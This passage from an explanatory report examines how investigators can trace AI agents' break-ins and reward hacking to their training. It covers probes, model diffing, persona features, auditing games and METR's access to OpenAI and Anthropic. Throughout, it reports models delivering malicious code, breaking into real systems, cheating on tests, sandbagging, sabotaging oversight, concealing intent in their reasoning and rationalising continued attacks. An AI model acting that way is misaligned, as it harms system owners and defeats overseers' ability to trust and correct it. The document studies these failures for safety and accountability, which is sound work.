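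The investigator should also check that the model can still break in during the office version when someone authorizes it to. Otherwise, it may have avoided intrusions only because it couldn't carry them out in the new setting. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that an edit may not fully remove the feature it targets, or may change something else at the same time. For example, an office task might be shorter than the CTF it replaces, which gives the agent less time to try forbidden methods.

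Good behavior in the office setting doesn't prove that the model has no general tendency to misbehave, either. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common treatments for emergent misalignment can stop it from appearing in standard tests, though contextual triggers can still bring it out. CTF wording could be one of those triggers. If so, the misbehavior could have come from unrelated training and still show up only in CTFs.

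Signs of being tested can change the results in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
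| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of being in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra may instead look more dangerous than it is, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated and might attack less often if it believed its targets were real. An investigator could estimate these effects by varying the realism of a probe, but the comparison would fail if the model recognized every version as a test.

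### When ten results are worth little more than one

The two models that never tried to deliver malicious code gave different reasons for holding back. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers. They would probably behave differently if attacking became easier, but counting attacks doesn't reveal this difference. Similarly, if two training histories lead to the same behavior in every situation an investigator tries, repeating those tests won't distinguish them.

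More often, a result will fit one history slightly better than another. Suppose an investigator considers two explanations equally likely, and a probe produces intrusions with probability 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the second. If intrusions occur, the probability of the first explanation becomes

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%.

Ten independent results like this one multiply the odds by 1.2 each time:

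1.2¹⁰ / (1.2¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 86%.

That would be useful evidence, but tests of a single model are rarely independent, because they share the model's training, its habits in long tasks and its ability to recognize tests. If the ten probes provide only as much information as two independent ones, the probability is 1.44 / 2.44, or about 59%. Repeating one probe a thousand times doesn't solve this. It gives a precise rate for that situation, but the rate may be about equally likely under both histories.

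Selective reporting can do even more damage. Suppose the investigator ran 20 independent probes, and ten of them produced no intrusions. Each of those has probability 0.4 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second, so it multiplies the odds by 0.8. All 20 results together give

(1.2 × 0.8)¹⁰ / ((1.2 × 0.8)¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 40%.

The second explanation is slightly more likely given the full set of probes, although the first would have had an 86% chance given the ten intrusions alone. As with attribution methods, investigators should name their probes in advance and report every result.

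The figures of 0.6 and 0.5 also have to be estimated, ideally from a set of models with known histories, some trained on CTFs and some not, all given the same probe. Outsiders can build such a set from small open models, but they can't be sure the rates would hold for a much larger closed model. If the true figures were both 0.5, the ten results together would provide no evidence either way.

### What a chain of thought can establish

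A chain of thought is often the best available evidence of what a model was trying to do at a particular moment. It was the main reason investigators could identify the Hugging Face attackers' interest in their scorer. But the written reasoning may not have produced the action, so experiments have to test whether it did.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its behavior is to replace the reasoning and see whether the outcome changes. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this with 2,419 wrong answers from two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, after prompts had led them to underperform deliberately. When the researchers substituted reasoning from a normal run, the models gave the right answer in 99.3% of cases. The paper concludes that the original reasoning faithfully represented the decision to underperform.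 The result shows that the answers depended on the written reasoning, but sound reasoning would probably lead to a right answer whatever had caused the wrong one.

Aditya and Gerson made a narrower change to R1's reasoning by having it replace each sentence it wrote about its earlier copy with a different one. Its rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so those sentences contributed to the deception. But the drop was much smaller than the one from changing who wrote the note, which suggests that the note also influenced R1 in ways that its explicit remarks don't show.

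*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews further evidence that a model's stated reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invented plausible reasoning for an answer that someone had already suggested. In another experiment, agents trained under strong optimization pressure learned to keep their intent out of their chain of thought while they continued to cheat. So harmless-looking reasoning can be a product of training.

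A model's failure to mention cheating or harm in its reasoning is also weak evidence. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained two open models to cheat. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before doing so, and Kimi didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in runs where models continued an attack, between 11% and 57% included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model.

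False reasoning can still be informative if its errors all favor the same conclusion. When the institute asked Mythos 5 whether the project's owner was real, 90% of its answers cited an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a simulation, though many human programmers use such files. The researchers cataloged 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models, and all of them favored the conclusion that the situation was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have favored the conclusion that the owner was real. The pattern is good evidence of a bias toward continuing the task, but someone who took each argument at face value would miss it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the company's own Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk.

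Even a sincere statement of motive may reflect chance. A comment on *Why did my model do that?* describes a game where the model could cheat to learn a secret number. Whether it cheated depended heavily on how much it reflected on its situation in the first few paragraphs, before it had interacted with the environment. Some runs settled at a cheating rate of about 80% and others near zero. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes such randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Rerunning the agent may therefore never reproduce its original line of thought.

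A model's behavior and stated reasoning don't show what happened in training. An agent may write about satisfying a grader because of rewards in training, text about graders in its pretraining data, or its instructions. Rewards change a model's weights but leave no record that the model can consult later. The reasoning that outsiders receive may also be incomplete or altered.

### Asking a model how it was trained

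Models can describe traits they acquired in training with some accuracy. For *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on incorrect trivia or insecure code to make them misaligned, then on correct answers or secure code. The harmfulness of the models' answers, their stated intentions and their self-ratings rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. The researchers leave open whether the models were observing themselves or had adopted a character that describes itself as harmful. In either case, a high self-rating doesn't show whether the trivia or the code caused the misalignment.

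A denial is less informative, because developers can train a model to hide a trait. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as loyalty to a particular country. The models don't confess to these behaviors when asked. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising approach, in which researchers implant known behaviors in many copies of a model and use the copies to train an add-on that makes related models describe what they have learned. This requires access to the weights, and describing a learned behavior is still easier than identifying the training that caused it.

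Models also act in ways that they reject in hypothetical cases. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared choices in written dilemmas with behavior on real coding tasks that included a faulty test. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, and Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one twice. On the coding tasks, Kimi cheated in 83 of 120 attempts and Gemini in all 120. Kimi was much more open about it, clearly explaining the conflict in 70 of its 83 cases, while Gemini never did. The models' stated principles therefore poorly predicted their conduct.

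A model's answers can also depend on their apparent audience. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Investigators asking a model about its training should word the same question in several ways and also ask models known not to have had the suspected training. If those models' answers also describe being rewarded for hacking, such answers are probably guesses prompted by the question.

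### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a way to test whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. An outsider might use it to check whether a model was trained on write-ups of hacking competitions. The usual tests require the probability that the model gives to each word, which many commercial services don't provide.

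A model may assign a high probability to the text of a write-up because it was trained on that write-up or on another account of the same challenge, or just because the text consists of standard commands. Before treating a positive result as proof, an investigator needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it flags texts that were not in the training data.

In 2024, Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues argued that ordinary membership inference cannot prove that a text was in a model's training data, because nobody can properly measure how often it wrongly flags texts that were not. Measuring this would require texts that were just as likely to be included but were left out, or new versions of the model trained without the text in question. Investigators often use texts published after the model's training ended instead. But those texts mention newer software and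 events, so a test can separate the two groups by age without detecting anything about training.

Results on large models have also been weak. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that standard tests for whether a text was in a model's pretraining data barely did better than guessing on models with up to 12 billion weights. Such models are trained on most documents only once or a few times, among billions of others. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves stronger traces. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models memorize implanted text word for word, and presents a way to recover it without the weights or the training data. A commercial model's post-training mixes many subjects, so this method would probably work less well on the models in the 2026 incidents.

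A sound test of whether a model trained on a particular write-up is possible if someone plans it before training. The organizer of a hacking competition could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one of them, chosen at random, in a write-up, and keep the other 999 secret. After a new model comes out, the organizer ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the write-up or a copy of it, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Because the string was chosen at random, the test has a known false-positive rate, which ordinary tests lack. But this method can't be used for write-ups that developers have already collected.

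Proof that a text was in a model's training data would still do little to explain why the model hacks. Most large models, including those that have never attacked anyone, were probably trained on public write-ups. A membership test might also show that the developer used the text of a certain capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge in reinforcement learning, but the text would be the same whether the scorer rewarded an honest solution or a break-in by an unintended route.

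## What do a model's weights reveal about its training?

Training affects a model only by changing its weights, so whatever a model has learned about hacking must be in them. But the weights don't record when or why each one changed, and a single weight can affect thousands of unrelated behaviors. Researchers therefore usually run text through the model and examine the intermediate numbers it computes, rather than reading the weights directly. They often compare these numbers with those from an earlier version of the same model.

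### Activations, probes and features

These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone with the weights can record them for each token of text without knowing anything about the training.

A linear probe tests a model's activations for one chosen concept. A researcher collects activations from two labeled sets of text, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a list of numbers w so that the score w · h is high for activations h from one set and low for the other. The probe then gives new text a single score. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that probes can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe for "this server belongs to someone else" could be perfectly accurate on an agent that attacks the server anyway.

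A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in activations from a large amount of text and learns a long list of directions, called features, so that each activation is roughly a sum of just a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the features, and most of the strengths f are zero. For new text, the method gives the active features and their strengths. A person or another AI model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and labels it, for example, as "sarcasm".

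A feature can be active without affecting the model's behavior, so researchers test its effect by steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text and see whether the behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar check for probes, in which researchers compare the features a probe responds to with the features whose removal changes the behavior.

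Model diffing compares two versions of a model, usually from before and after some training, and lists the differences. One simple method runs both versions on the same prompts and measures how much each feature's average strength changed. Another, called a crosscoder, learns a single list of features for both versions and identifies those that only one version has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that training can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. A feature that seems to come from the later training may therefore have been in the model already.

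### Reading the subject of narrow training

If the later training was narrow, even a very simple comparison can show what it was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Other researchers had designed these kinds of models for experiments, for example by training them on documents with false facts or on risky financial advice.

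The researchers ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through each model and its original version. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first five tokens and averaged the differences over all the passages. They converted the average difference into related words and also used it to steer the model, which made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", although the web passages had nothing to do with baking.

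To find out how useful these traces were, the researchers gave them to an AI investigator based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the training. A second model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details:

| What the investigator had | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
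|---|---|---|
| Traces and five prompts to both versions | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty prompts to both versions, without traces | 39% | 1% |

The traces were therefore much more useful than extra conversation with the model. The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples concerned one subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations containing this constant representation with the original model's values, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

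Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 fine-tuning documents already had a large effect, and with 40,000 added passages the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in the case of the smallest Llama model, and this may explain some of the drop.

### Traces of a model trained on many tasks

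A commercial agent trains on thousands of different tasks, which should make the trace of any one group much fainter. Suppose that training on one subject shifts the average activation by 1 unit. If a developer divides the same amount of training among 100 subjects that each push in an unrelated direction, each contributes a shift of 0.01, and the combined shift has a length of

√(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1.

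Each subject now accounts for 1% of the squared length of a shift that is a tenth as long. But if training on all 100 subjects also rewards a common habit, such as finding out what the grader checks, the subjects' pushes in that direction add up to a full unit. Diffing might therefore be better at finding a general habit than at finding the tasks that taught it.

Real training is less tidy, and it may not leave a readable trace even when its examples have a lot in common. Minder and colleagues found little or no detectable trace of ordinary chat training, whose examples are alike in many ways, and only partial traces of training for a broader specialty. However, narrow training remained readable when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained one, even though the difference between those models also included all the chat training. A batch of capture-the-flag tasks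 at the very end of training might therefore leave a readable trace, while the same tasks spread through a long and varied run might not.

Better methods can recover some of the signal. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' next-token predictions instead of their activations. It found more relevant words than the earlier method at every mixing ratio tested, and an AI investigator did better with those words.

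*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies a broader kind of training, which teaches models to reason at length before answering. In a model with 7 billion weights, it traced hesitation words such as "wait" to only about 2.5% of the features that represented the effect of this training. The hesitation also depended largely on computations the original model could already do. If hacking works the same way, even a complete list of what training changed would leave out much of the mechanism behind it.

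Researchers may not need the weights to find what changed in a model's behavior. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders with a method in which a language model describes the differences in natural language, and the two performed about equally well. With the weights, however, researchers can test whether an internal difference causes the behavioral one.

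### The character behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI researchers ran such a test on emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that narrow training can cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and steered the model with each one. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

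The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, good and bad. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes bad advice more likely, and this also makes the character's other behavior more likely.

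Their experiments with reinforcement learning support this explanation. A grader that rewarded bad advice also made o3-mini broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number, with far less information than a written example. Such a broad effect from so little information is easier to explain if the model already had the character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds more direct evidence. It identified the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compared them with random ones.

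The toxic persona feature can also become more active before the behavior appears. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. High activation is therefore a useful warning sign but weak evidence about what a model will do.

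Training can weaken good characters as well as strengthen bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several features related to a helpful assistant became less active after training on bad advice, and that steering experiments linked these features causally to good behavior.

The features that change most are not always the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore scored each feature by its estimated effect on a particular answer:

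score ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is how the loss on the answer changes with the activation. A feature gets a high score only if it is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. The researchers compared good and bad answers that one model gave to the same prompts, so they didn't need an earlier version of the model. Steering tests showed that this method found more features that controlled misalignment than ordinary diffing did. The method is attractive for investigating hacking because the same agent will often attack in some runs and not in others.

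### From features back to documents

If bad characters come from pretraining, it might be possible to find the text they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They selected 126 features that had changed during misaligned fine-tuning and seemed relevant, but only 25 caused misalignment when used to steer the models. How much a feature had changed did not predict whether it would cause misalignment. Steering with the strongest feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

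They then searched a million web documents for those that activated 23 of these features most. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. To see whether such text could cause misalignment, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples made from it. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B, with the bad-advice model for comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
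|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 35.0% |
| Human-written documents that activated the feature, lightly edited | 4.6% |
| AI-written questions and answers based on those documents | 10.4% |
| AI-written questions and answers based on random documents | 4.0% |

The human-written documents also made 32% of the answers incoherent, so even the 4.6% is doubtful. The subject of the documents mattered, since the AI-written examples had a larger effect when based on the selected documents than on random ones. But the subject also had to come in the form of an assistant's answer, or perhaps in the style of AI-written text, and the experiment doesn't show which. If the same is true of hacking, human-written accounts of break-ins would do less to make a model willing to attack than records of AI agents carrying out attacks.

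None of this shows that the documents created the features. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. They searched a public collection in place of the models' undisclosed pretraining data, and they could not afford to repeat pretraining without such documents.

Tracing a behavior to post-training examples is easier because there are fewer of them. Concept Influence does this for a direction inside the network, and Habibi and colleagues do it for a readable model built from features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool made of two modified copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and these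 descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible.

The tool can also help detect when a model recognizes a test. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this in its answers or reasoning. But the descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm its findings by other methods. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a strong reason for this caution. When the researchers began the training with implausible descriptions, the finished tool rebuilt activations almost as accurately as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

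### Searching for an objective that someone planted

Researchers measure how well investigations work with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behavior and another group tries to find it. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective related to reward hacking. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams discovered the objective.

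In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests than they could. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did.

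| Game | Investigators | What they could use | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One team of three or four people | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 5 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team | The same, plus further training of the models | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent | About 2,100 test transcripts | 5 of 5 |

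The difficulty of the models probably explains most of the difference between the two games. Access to the internals did not decide the results. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms over habits such as double negatives. In the other game, the researcher succeeded by reading transcripts, and the AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs.

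AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors, allows a more controlled comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times with each tool. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has another model write many text openings for the audited model to continue, and it requires no access to the weights. Tools that used the models' internals improved results on some models and worsened them on others.

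Finding relevant evidence was often easier than understanding it. One AuditBench model wrote the expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Internal access can still be valuable with a better tool, since Shenoy and colleagues later got the best results on AuditBench with their introspection adapters.

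Access to training data can make an auditing game much easier. Anthropic found that an auditor had won one such game by using interpretability tools to find the data that implanted the objective. When Anthropic withheld the data, an auditor with the written descriptions of activations still failed in most attempts, but it found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools.

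### Why an unplanned behavior is harder

A planted objective has a definite origin that the organizers know, so they can tell the investigators afterward whether their conclusions were right. The organizers usually add the objective near the end of training with a small, uniform set of examples, which is the kind of training that leaves readable traces.

Investigators studying a hacking agent have none of these advantages. The agent's behavior may have come from pretraining, several groups of tasks and the way they interacted, so it may have no single cause. The version from just before the relevant training may not exist, or investigators may not know which version that is. They also have no known correct answer to check their explanation against, so they could remain confident in a wrong one indefinitely.

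Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their own success with GPT-4o. They already knew what the misbehavior was, could produce it easily, and compared models separated by a brief, narrow period of training. They expect that studying the effects of longer and broader training will require other tools.

Planted behaviors are harder to identify in one respect, because the people who plant them often try to fool investigators. An accidental habit might be easy to see in the model's reasoning, as the interest in the scorer was in the Hugging Face case. An auditing game normally ends once investigators have identified the behavior. In the Hugging Face case, investigators already know what the agents did and roughly what they were after, but they still have to find out which training produced the behavior.

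### Which training built the mechanism

Activation differences can reveal what a model learned without revealing what data it was trained on. Minder and colleagues studied a model that had picked up a preference for cats by training only on number sequences, which another model with that preference had generated. The activation differences produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", and the AI investigator concluded that the model had been "finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content". The investigator received full marks for identifying the preference, but it was wrong about the training data.

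Steering can show that the toxic persona feature causes malicious answers, but not what kind of training led to them. The feature was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, whether the bad advice had been about health, law or cars. The wider pattern of features was somewhat more informative. Models trained on obviously bad advice tended to have active features for sarcasm, those trained on subtly bad advice had an active feature for understatement, and those trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. Comparing a model's pattern with those of enough models whose training is known might narrow down how it was trained, but this would be much less reliable for a model trained on all these kinds of data at once.

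*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) is the most complete attempt to connect a mechanism to its training. It studies induction heads, small parts of a network that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. The researchers used influence functions to estimate which training examples strengthened these heads, then retrained models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads' development, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. Repeating the influential examples made the heads develop sooner. Many of these examples were repetitive computer-generated text, such as database entries, which few people would have picked out by reading the data.

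Experiments showed that the influential examples affected the development of induction heads, but mainly its timing. The models eventually developed induction heads of similar strength with or without those examples, because ordinary text also rewards continuing a pattern. A habit of getting around restrictions could develop in the same way if many different tasks reward it. A developer who removed the most influential tasks and retrained only briefly would then see the habit disappear and conclude that those tasks had caused it, even though it would return with longer training.

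## What access would outside investigators need, and who can require it?

Nearly every method of tracing a behavior to its training needs something that only the developer has. What outsiders can conclude therefore depends on what the developer agrees to share, or what the law makes it share. The table lists six kinds of access and the strongest conclusion about causes that each can normally support:

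| Access | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The public model | A certain change to the prompt, tools or task makes similar behavior more or less common in the released model |
| Transcripts of the incident | What the agents did, in what order, and what reasons they wrote down |
| The exact model and harness | Which features of the situation the behavior depended on, and how often it recurs |
| Weights and checkpoints | Roughly when in training the behavior appeared, and which internal features help produce it |
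| Searches over training data and rollouts | Whether training contained similar behavior, how often, and whether it earned rewards |
| Ablations on request | Whether the behavior disappears or becomes rarer when training leaves out a suspected ingredient |

These kinds of access work best together. Investigators who have the model but not the transcripts may recreate the wrong situation, and those who have only the transcripts can't test their explanations. To run an ablation, investigators need a suspected cause to remove, which they usually find by searching the training records.

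Investigators who search the training rollouts can show that a behavior was trained more easily than they can rule it out. For example, a few highly scored break-ins are enough to show that training rewarded break-ins. To conclude that training never rewarded them, investigators need complete records and a search that would have found any rewarded break-in.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what partial access can achieve. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16, instead of the two days originally planned. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had contact with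 the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators also received the messages from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their behavior. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

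So the investigators could look for causes in the test but not in the training. Asking about the test was reasonable and the answer was useful, but someone who read only the seven answers could easily conclude that the test was the main cause, because it was the only possible cause they covered.

These limits ruled out several causal questions:

| Question | What the investigators lacked |
|---|---|
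| Had training rewarded similar break-ins? | Training rollouts and their scores, including those from May |
| Would the internal model have attacked if its task had been solvable, or if it could have quit? | A way to run the model |
| Why did some agents find the message board when most didn't? | Transcripts from agents that never found it |
| When did the model acquire this tendency? | Checkpoints |
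| Which training tasks would OpenAI have to change to prevent it? | Ablations |

The missing transcripts are easy to overlook, but they would help investigators compare the agents on the board with all agents. Suppose 90% of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. That would be strong evidence that impossible tasks mattered if only 20% of all agents had them, but no evidence if 90% did. OpenAI's report later gave the share of tasks that no model had solved. METR had not seen that report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims.

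METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. Investigators looking for causes in training would start with that kind of information.

### Was the investigation independent?

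Critics complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. The investigation concentrated on one week, but agents had used secret message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after July 13. Critics also objected that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because that model had taken part in the attack. Their most serious complaint was that OpenAI had too much control. It set the scope, could redact the report, and can decide whether to invite METR next time. Some critics wanted an investigator more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence.

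METR defends the arrangement by saying that its limits were disclosed and that OpenAI was forthcoming within them. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It secured the right to describe the scope and terms publicly, and it says the report notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI also raised the limit on the investigators' AI tools from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR agrees that relying on GPT-5.6 Sol was a serious limitation and says it can't rule out that the model misled it. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and people could not have read them all in six days.

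METR also acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

This admission supports the critics' point about incentives. But the report contradicted OpenAI's first account of the agents' goals, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI dictated the findings. The bigger problem was probably that OpenAI controlled which questions the investigators could ask.

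### The access METR proposed

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The researchers would have four kinds of access:

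- They could run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations.
- They could read complete transcripts or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened.
- They could interview staff.
- They could run classifiers over the training data, meaning that an AI model would read the data and flag incidents like the one under investigation.

For the most thorough investigations, METR adds ablations. It wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behavior, whether the behavior appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

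OpenAI gave the investigators access to the transcripts and allowed the interviews. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model behind most of the attack. Their investigation included no search of the training data and no ablations.

Of the missing items, the search would probably have been the most useful for the effort required. OpenAI had the tools, because it searched millions of its own rollouts after the attack. Outsiders who repeated that search could look for behavior that OpenAI hadn't thought of, measure how often the classifier raised false alarms, and compare the scores of attempts with and without the behavior.

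More access won't be enough if nobody agrees on how to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. Companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control or for tracing behavior to training. Two competent investigators could read the same rollouts and disagree about whether a rewarded workaround explains a later break-in. If the evidence is public, other researchers can judge who is right.

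### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The terms are more generous than OpenAI's were. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. That should let METR ask directly about training, though Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't mention ablations.

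METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates contained no report on these incidents in late November, but the list also omits the report on the Hugging Face attack, so this isn't conclusive. Eight weeks from September would have ended in November, so METR may have extended the work or still be writing it up.

The investigation was useful before it began, because while gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. One of them contained the fourth incident. Anthropic has also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, so anyone can check how Anthropic interpreted it.

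METR's other recent work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could redact their review or block its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access".

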